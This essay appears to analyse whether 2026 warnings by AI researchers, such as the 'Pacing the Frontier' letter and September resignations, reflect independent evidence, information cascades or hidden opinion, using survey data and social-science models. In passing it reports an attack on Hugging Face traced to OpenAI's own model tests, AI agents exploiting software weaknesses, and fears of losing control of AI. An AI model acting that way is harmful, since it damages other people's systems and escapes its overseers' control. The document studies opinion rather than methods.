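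The 70 comments on the first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* are easier to compare with one another. Six clearly describe a change the writer had seen at work or failed to predict. Dawn Song of Meta cites tests from her group showing that AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training at Anthropic, says that models do more of that work every month. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote code a year earlier and now only gives Claude instructions. Matthew Rahtz of Google has tested models for three years and still calls recent progress a shock. Stephanie Chan of Google and Max Kaufmann of Anthropic also say that progress has exceeded their expectations.

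These observations come separately from three companies, as convergent evidence should. But they mostly support the claim that AI is progressing quickly, and only indirectly support the claim that people could lose control of it. Song adds that deliberate pacing may never be necessary.

Chan reports being surprised every few months, even though she keeps updating her predictions. Someone with unbiased forecasts should be surprised by slow progress as often as by fast progress, and would see five fast surprises in a row only about 3% of the time. Chan's comment suggests that her earlier forecasts were too low. Experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament had also underestimated progress. If many researchers did the same, some of the earlier lack of concern was also a shared error.

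At least five comments cite other people's views. Song and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI mention how many researchers or experts expect AI to speed up its own development. Jon Wolverton of Google says that most industry leaders put an uncomfortably high probability on disaster. Chan says that leaders such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind support the ability to slow down, and Walker Smith of Meta begins with "Hassabis was right". Song and Chan also describe their own observations, so citing others does not prove copying.

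John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gives a different kind of reason for signing. He says the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Jeff Klingner of Google likewise argues that coordination becomes possible once people at all the companies can see that the others also want to slow down. People with this aim have a reason to publish their names together, because a lone signature creates little common knowledge. The appearance of many names on a single day is then intentional, and is little evidence of when or why each person became worried.

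Most of the other commenters describe the race between companies and countries, or say that it would be prudent to prepare. Several sound reluctant. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his comment a "conflicted endorsement", and Danny Sawyer of Google warns that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. An anonymous Meta employee thinks people have exaggerated the security capabilities of the leading models. Anthropic's Joe Carlsmith just links to an essay he published in March, four months before the letter. These people had evidently thought about the question for themselves.

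Only Smith mentions the attack on Hugging Face by name. Outsiders gave it much more weight. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, whom thezvi quotes, said that AI developers were worried "especially after last week's incident". But David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that many signatories probably felt a general unease with many causes. The comments fit Krueger's account better, though some people may have written theirs before OpenAI disclosed the attack, or avoided a subject that embarrassed colleagues. The letter is about AI systems that automate AI research, so signatories had reason to comment on that.

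The comments show that the list contains some separate evidence, but not how much. Commenters are a small and probably unusual minority of signatories, and people who sign because their friends did may be the least likely to explain why. In the blog post *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, gives agreement with the statement as the only reason for signing. O'Callahan also knows some of the other signatories and vouches for their sincerity. O'Callahan could have reached this view alone or by talking with them.

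### September 2026

Many of the people who issued warnings in September had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so counting the letter and the September statements as separate waves counts them twice. The letter's signatories include Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its head of strategic futures Dean Ball, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Pachocki then published an essay saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Ball wrote that a real loss of control was possible. At the end of September, Nanda put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more in a video described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

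They said more in September than in July, when they had asked the government to help develop tools. In September Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a probability. Coxon's warning added little to Adler's of January 2025, yet Fortune (2026) suggests it may have been the first warning about AI to reach the mainstream, so the message alone can't explain the response. By September the public had heard about the July attack. Coxon also had a senior colleague's public support, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says made the warning much more explosive.

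New evidence arrived at the same time. In the six days that ended with Coxon's resignation, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, announced its automated research intern and revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Someone who became alarmed that week could have been responding to Coxon, to Hubinger, to OpenAI's results or to all three.

The order within the week is clearer. Hubinger was explicitly replying to Coxon. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports that Amodei published a call for a slowdown on 12 September and that three other leaders then backed it. Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the direction correct. All three had seen Amodei's call before they responded, and their replies contained no new evidence. On timing alone, these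 endorsements resemble a cascade more than anything else in the sequence does.

Earlier statements by Musk, Hassabis and Altman make a cascade less likely. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023. On 14 July, Hassabis had proposed a body to test models before release, and Altman had talked about the need to pace development later that month. Amodei's essay probably affected when they spoke more than what they believed. They also had a commercial reason to follow, since a company loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. That reason would exist even if they learned nothing about the danger from Amodei's essay.

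Some later endorsements rest on earlier ones. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a protest on 20 October, quotes Hubinger's 10% estimate under the heading "In their own words". People who joined the walkout because of that quotation increased the number of worried people without adding evidence for the estimate.

Public concern also predates these events. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The survey came nine months before the attack on Hugging Face and eleven months before Coxon resigned.

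### Data that would separate influence from events

The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* probably already have some of the most useful records, including when they invited each person, when that person signed and who passed on the invitation. If many people ignored an invitation in early July but signed on 22 July, the disclosure of the attack would be the likely cause. If signatures instead spread from one team to the next regardless of the day's news, influence between colleagues would be more likely.

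If the next organisers showed the existing names to only a random half of the people they invited, and also sent the invitations in random order, they could compare the influence of the names with the effect of an incident. Suppose that one happens halfway through, and that these percentages of each group sign:

| | Invited before the incident | Invited after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no names | 10% | 25% |
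| Saw the existing names | 14% | 29% |

Here the names add 4 percentage points and the incident adds 15, so most of the increase would come from the incident. If the figures in the bottom row were 30% and 45%, the names would matter more. The random order is essential, because organisers who start with the keenest people would see the response rate fall for that reason alone. Colleagues also talk, so assigning whole teams to each group would be better than assigning individuals.

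People also learn about the same incident at different times, which creates a natural version of this experiment. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, and OpenAI's staff could have known before the public did. If the letter was already circulating, signatures prompted by the evidence should have come first from OpenAI employees who knew about the attack, and from others only after 21 July. If people were copying each other, signatures should instead have spread between friends and along reporting lines, including among people who had not yet heard the news.

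## Gaps between private and public opinion

In the economists' model of an information cascade, people believe what they say, so an anonymous poll would not reveal a gap between their private and public opinions. Dan, the third researcher in line, had a reassuring test result of his own, but after seeing two colleagues sign he put the chance of danger at 57%. His signature therefore matched his private belief, even though it went against his own test result. If a pollster had promised him secrecy and asked whether the system was more likely dangerous than safe, he would have answered "dangerous".

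If a confidential poll finds people rejecting views they publicly endorse, the gap points to preference falsification, not an information cascade. Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for hiding one's real view, or stating a view one doesn't hold, because of social pressure.

### What to ask a signatory

To reveal a cascade, a pollster would have to ask what people thought before they heard from anyone else. Suppose a hundred researchers have each tested an AI system with a test that is right 70% of the time, and they are in a cascade of signing. All of them would say they now think the system is probably dangerous. If the pollster asked what their own test had suggested, about 30 would say "safe" if the system is dangerous, and about 70 if it isn't.

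| Why people endorse the claim | Do they believe it now? | Did they believe it before hearing others? |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Yes | Many did not |
| Preference falsification | Many do not | Many did not |
| Convergent evidence | Yes | Most did |

Few researchers could say what they would think about AI if they had never come across Bostrom or Hinton, and their memories are a poor guide. Kuran pointed out that after public opinion turns, people have a reason to claim they always held the winning view. It would be safer to ask people in advance. An AI company could record new employees' estimates of AI risk on their first day and again a year later, and see whether the estimates had moved towards those of their teams. Even then, a shift could reflect new evidence rather than colleagues' influence.

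### How silence breaks

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran describes people weighing the disapproval they expect for speaking honestly against the discomfort of hiding what they think. Disapproval usually shrinks as more people speak up, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used the example of a potential riot to show how a small difference in people's willingness to join can change what a whole crowd does. The same model can be applied to AI. Suppose 100 researchers all privately worry about AI, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. If these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first researcher speaks, the second follows, and eventually all 100 have spoken. If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first would speak and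 nobody would follow. The group would then look unconcerned, even though every researcher's belief about AI was the same as before.

Granovetter also showed that the result doesn't have to depend on one person. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, about four people end up speaking, but with a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone does. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everybody, including participants.

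From outside, the threshold model looks much like a cascade, because in both, early speakers matter a great deal and agreement can appear very quickly. But in a cascade people learn something about the issue from earlier speakers, or think they do, whereas in the threshold model they learn only that it is safer to speak. Confidential surveys taken before and after the change should therefore show that private beliefs shifted if there was a cascade, but not if the threshold model applies.

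### Embarrassment and fire alarms

Fear of looking foolish can keep people quiet about a danger they have noticed. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané piped what looked like smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students sitting alone reported it 75% of the time, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. In five out of eight groups of three real participants, no one reported the smoke. If three people each had an independent 75% chance of speaking up, all three would stay silent less than 2% of the time.

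Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, discusses this experiment in an essay about AI and embarrassment (Grace, 2021). The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding advocate of concern about AI, who argued that people are sitting in the smoke and waiting for a fire alarm. He said that an alarm works mainly by making it common knowledge that nobody will look silly for leaving, and that no event will do this for advanced AI before it is too late.

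Grace tentatively accepts that fear of looking scared makes people less cautious, but doubts that it paralyses them or that alarms remove it. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed even though a real fire alarm was ringing. Grace expects concern to grow slowly as evidence accumulates and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment, making it less awkward for others to follow. On this view, an alarm may be useful partly because it gives people something other than their own judgment to point to, much as a hypochondriac is easier to believe with a reading from a good medical device.

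The disagreement can be described in terms of thresholds, meaning how many others must speak before a person will. If thresholds are spread out evenly, as in Granovetter's first crowd, each person who speaks leads another to speak, and no alarm is needed. If most people need a large crowd before they will speak, a few brave people change nothing, and only something that reaches everyone at once will help. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 was an attempt to reach everyone at once, and so, in part, was *Pacing the Frontier*, which John Schulman signed to help create common knowledge. Researchers' public warnings have come in bursts, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than a steady increase would. But none of these bursts settled the matter, which is closer to what Grace expected.

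The smoke experiment also shows how hard it is to distinguish hidden fear from sincere calm. People who stayed in the room said afterwards that what they saw probably wasn't smoke. They may have been mistaking their own embarrassment for doubt. Darley and Latané leaned towards another explanation, that people fail to recognize danger when everyone around them is relaxed. In that case, a secret ballot in the room would have shown that people were sincerely unconcerned, as it would in an information cascade. AI researchers who dismissed the risk in 2014 might have been hiding fear, sincerely calm, or some of each.

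### The AI Impacts surveys

If many researchers were already worried but didn't say so publicly, confidential surveys from those years should show it. AI Impacts has run the same survey repeatedly since 2016, inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues.

| When researchers answered | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
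| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| June–August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

Respondents to the question behind the last column had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defines this as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided a probability of 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

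In 2023 each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The first was the question about extinction or severe disempowerment that Kauk later put to language models. The second added "within the next 100 years". Both had a median of 5%. The third asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and had a median of 10%. That is odd, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than through AI in general. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have raised the estimates.

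The surveys of 2022 and 2023 are especially useful because ChatGPT, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction all came between them. Concern had become far more respectable by October 2023, but the median estimate was still 5%.

Researchers did change their minds about the speed of AI progress. In 2022, their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060. In 2023 that date moved to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. So these surveys can detect a large change in opinion, but they did not find one about the danger.

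If a cascade of sincere dismissal had broken in 2023, the median risk estimate in confidential polls should have jumped. In the earlier example of researchers who start at 10% and won't sign below 50%, two alarming public tests are enough to end the silence. They raise the private estimates of people with alarming tests from 21% to 59%, and of people with reassuring tests from 4.5% to 21%. The median in a confidential poll would therefore nearly triple if the first group were the majority, and more than quadruple if the second were. Less dramatic public evidence would produce a smaller jump, but there should still have been one.

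The flat median fits the threshold model better. The median respondent in 2016 already gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, when colleagues were dismissing Bostrom's book as philosophy. If such researchers began to speak out in 2023, they did so more because it had become acceptable than because they had been persuaded.

Still, the surveys don't measure preference falsification directly, because nobody compared the anonymous answers with what the same people were saying in public. Someone who gives a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome may have kept quiet because the subject was outside their field or because no journalist had asked. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and Grace and colleagues found that 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. A researcher could also, therefore, praise AI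 at a conference and write "5%" on a survey form without hiding anything.

The figure may have stayed steady partly by accident. People like round numbers, and a median ignores changes that don't cross it. If everyone below 5% moved from 1% to 4%, and everyone above it from 10% to 30%, the median would stay the same while the average roughly tripled. The respondents also weren't the same people each time, and the field grew quickly. Some may have remembered the earlier result, since the paper on the 2016 survey was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts. If a researcher answered "5%" in 2023 because that is what researchers are known to say, the survey can't distinguish that answer from an independent one. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that a different team, Zhang and colleagues, got a median of 2% on a similar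 question.

AI Impacts has now published a fourth survey, conducted in 2024, titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. "Sooner" would extend the change of 2023. "Unsafe" doesn't by itself imply a rise, because the same word would have fitted a median of 5% in any of the earlier years. The survey predates the agent incidents of 2026, so it can't show how researchers responded to them.

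### Does asking about extinction create the answer?

In 2023, AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take a survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher expects.

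One complaint is that the survey's wording suggests extinction to respondents and invites them to put some number on it. The other is that the survey puts off people like Dietterich, so that those who respond are more worried than the field as a whole.

Grace answered critics in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods. The invitation did not reveal the topic, so worried researchers had no special reason to open it. AI Impacts offered payment and sent many reminders to reach people with no strong feelings. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before anything mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The medians would still be 5% even if the missing 5% had been the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the later question.

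That rules out the idea that people quit halfway in protest. But the 95% doesn't include Dietterich, who answered no questions, and it provides little evidence about the 85% who didn't take part. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. However, they grouped people by facts that can be looked up, such as where somebody works, and non-respondents' private estimates of extinction risk can't be. About half of the respondents put that risk at 5% or more. If researchers with that view had been twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be a third, and the true median would be below 5%.

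The objection about assuming human-level machines is easier to answer, because the more direct questions did not depend on that assumption and their medians were no lower. Dropping the assumption can lower an individual estimate. A researcher who thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone ever builds such machines, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone does, should put the overall danger by that route at 2.5%.

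Whether the wording plants the idea is harder to settle. AI Impacts tested several versions and treats their similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. But all of them mention extinction, so they can't show what people would say if nobody brought it up. The survey's results on timing show how much wording can matter. Respondents expected machines to be able to do all tasks by 2047 but all occupations only by 2116, even though the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

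These doubts apply more to the level of concern than to the trend. If a question inflates everyone's estimate, or a survey attracts worried people, the bias should be about the same each time. It could have hidden a real rise in concern between 2022 and 2023 only if it shrank as worry grew. That could have happened if the publicity of 2023 discouraged worried people from responding, but the publicity seems more likely to have encouraged them.

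### An open question

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, instead let researchers name their own fears. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. In June and July 2024, 7,595 of them started the survey, and the team analysed responses from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, allowing up to three categories per answer.

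| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

At most about 7% of researchers named anything close to loss of control, even if no answer fell into both of the last two categories. More named hype than extinction. 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 poll.

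O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. AI Impacts replies that the London survey has a much lower response rate, reports no attempt to measure who did not respond, and left out a fifth of the completed forms. The samples also differ, since the London list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, as well as people who build it.

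The 5% and 3% figures differ because one survey asked people for a probability and the other asked for their main worry, which depends on what comes to mind unprompted. Similarly, far more voters call extinction from AI likely than name AI among their top issues. Neither survey was more private than the other, so the contrast between their results is not a gap between private and public opinion.

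Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. It is hard to see what could worry someone more if they really believed that, yet hardly anybody in London's sample named it. Perhaps people worry about what is near and vivid, whatever the odds. Or perhaps many of the researchers improvised their 10% answers, which had little to do with how they usually think. The second possibility would weaken the case for preference falsification, because people can't have been hiding an opinion they first formed while filling in a questionnaire.

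The London survey gives a reason to be careful about inferring what researchers think from public silence or outcry. O'Donovan and colleagues begin by complaining that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate. If the most worried 3% write most of the open letters and essays, public discussion will sound far more alarmed than the field is. The group's public and private opinion would then differ even if every individual was honest. The survey also counts against strong herding toward concern among researchers, at least as of 2024, because most of them were still focused on other things a year after the statement on extinction.

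### From division to a majority for slowing down

Sandle reported in November 2026 that a majority of respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This looks like a change from the 2023 survey, in which researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). If the two surveys reached similar people and both let them answer confidentially, then private opinion changed, and people weren't only becoming more willing to say what they had always thought.

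Wanting to slow AI development is a view about policy, though, and it can spread while estimates of extinction risk stay the same. A researcher might have put the chance of extinction at 5% since 2016. Back then, the researcher expected decades to prepare and saw no reason to slow development. In 2026, with AI systems doing a growing share of AI research, the same 5% could be a good reason to ask for more time.

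Sandle's summary says the survey suggests that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", though fear of extinction was never confined to that group. The median estimate of 5% in 2016 came from ordinary authors at machine learning conferences. Most of them, unlike the campaigners, were not in the habit of talking about the risk.

### Hidden worry and hidden doubt in AI companies

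Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the best-known testimony about the gap between private and public opinion at AI companies. In posts from September 2026, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, and added that this "is not a marketing stunt".

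This contradicts Kayser-Bril's suspicion that executives talk about extinction because it serves them. Coxon's account implies that company leaders feel more alarm than they show, while Kayser-Bril's suspicion implies that they feel less. Coxon had far better access, having heard these people speak with no journalist present, and gave up a job to say so. But this is one person's account of other people's conversations, and executives are also performing when they talk to employees in private, since those who want safety-minded staff to stay have good reason to sound worried. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) also reports Coxon's complaint that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of racing towards superintelligence. People can sincerely and often express a fear that has little effect on what they do.

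Leading figures in AI already report substantial risk, which limits how much concern they could be concealing. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording, and Amodei has publicly put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

Signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* give a rough measure of the gap among employees. About 24% of the people on the first-day list signed anonymously, so the named signatures understated support among signatories by about a quarter. Some anonymous signatories may have feared their managers, and others online abuse or awkward questions from relatives. Employees who agreed but didn't sign would add to the gap.

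An Anthropic engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated has had no comparable letter to sign, by name or anonymously. If the engineer's team leader and half the team have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, telling them about these doubts may be unpleasant. None of the evidence about AI companies so far would reveal this kind of silence, which would make concern there look more solid than it is. Field's survey of AI experts showed that doubt is easy to find outside the companies when somebody asks. Doubters may be rarer, though, in a company whose founders talk openly about catastrophe, because they don't apply or don't stay.

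Social scientists use list experiments to measure opinions that people won't admit to, even on an anonymous form. Half of the employees would see three harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half would see the same three plus "My colleagues exaggerate the risk of extinction from AI". If the first group averages 1.40 and the second 1.65, about 25% of employees agree with the extra statement. If only 10% agree when asked directly, roughly 15% are hiding their opinion. Replacing the extra statement with "My company plays down the risk of extinction" would measure hidden worry in the same way.

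The method's weakness is that it needs a lot of people. With 500 in each half, the estimate of 25% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so a gap of 15 points would be barely detectable. Anthropic and OpenAI are large enough to run it, but most AI safety groups aren't.

### What people think others think

Preference falsification lasts longest when people misjudge one another's views. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but each believes the others don't. AI researchers in 2016 could easily have been in that position. Half of those who answered the survey put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5% or more, but the remarks they heard at conferences would have led them to guess a much lower figure for their colleagues.

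The closest thing to a direct measurement, from the 2022 persuasion tournament, points the other way. The participants most worried about AI in the long term overestimated how worried the others were, so they evidently didn't feel alone. But many of the experts there moved in effective altruist circles, where talk of AI catastrophe was normal long before 2023, so their experience is weak evidence about a typical author at a machine learning conference.

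AI Impacts could easily test whether researchers misjudge one another's concern by asking each respondent to its next survey, "What share of your fellow respondents will put the probability at 10% or more?" In 2023 the correct answer was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. If the typical guess were 15%, researchers would be underestimating one another's concern, and many might be staying quiet unnecessarily. If it were 70%, some of the public agreement would rest on an overestimate of how many researchers are concerned, and sceptics would be the ones staying quiet.

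Publishing the answer would then change what it measured. A worried researcher who learns that two in five colleagues share the worry may now be over the threshold for speaking. The earlier surveys could already have had some of this effect. The resulting warnings would look like new alarm to outsiders, even if the median in the next confidential survey were still 5%.
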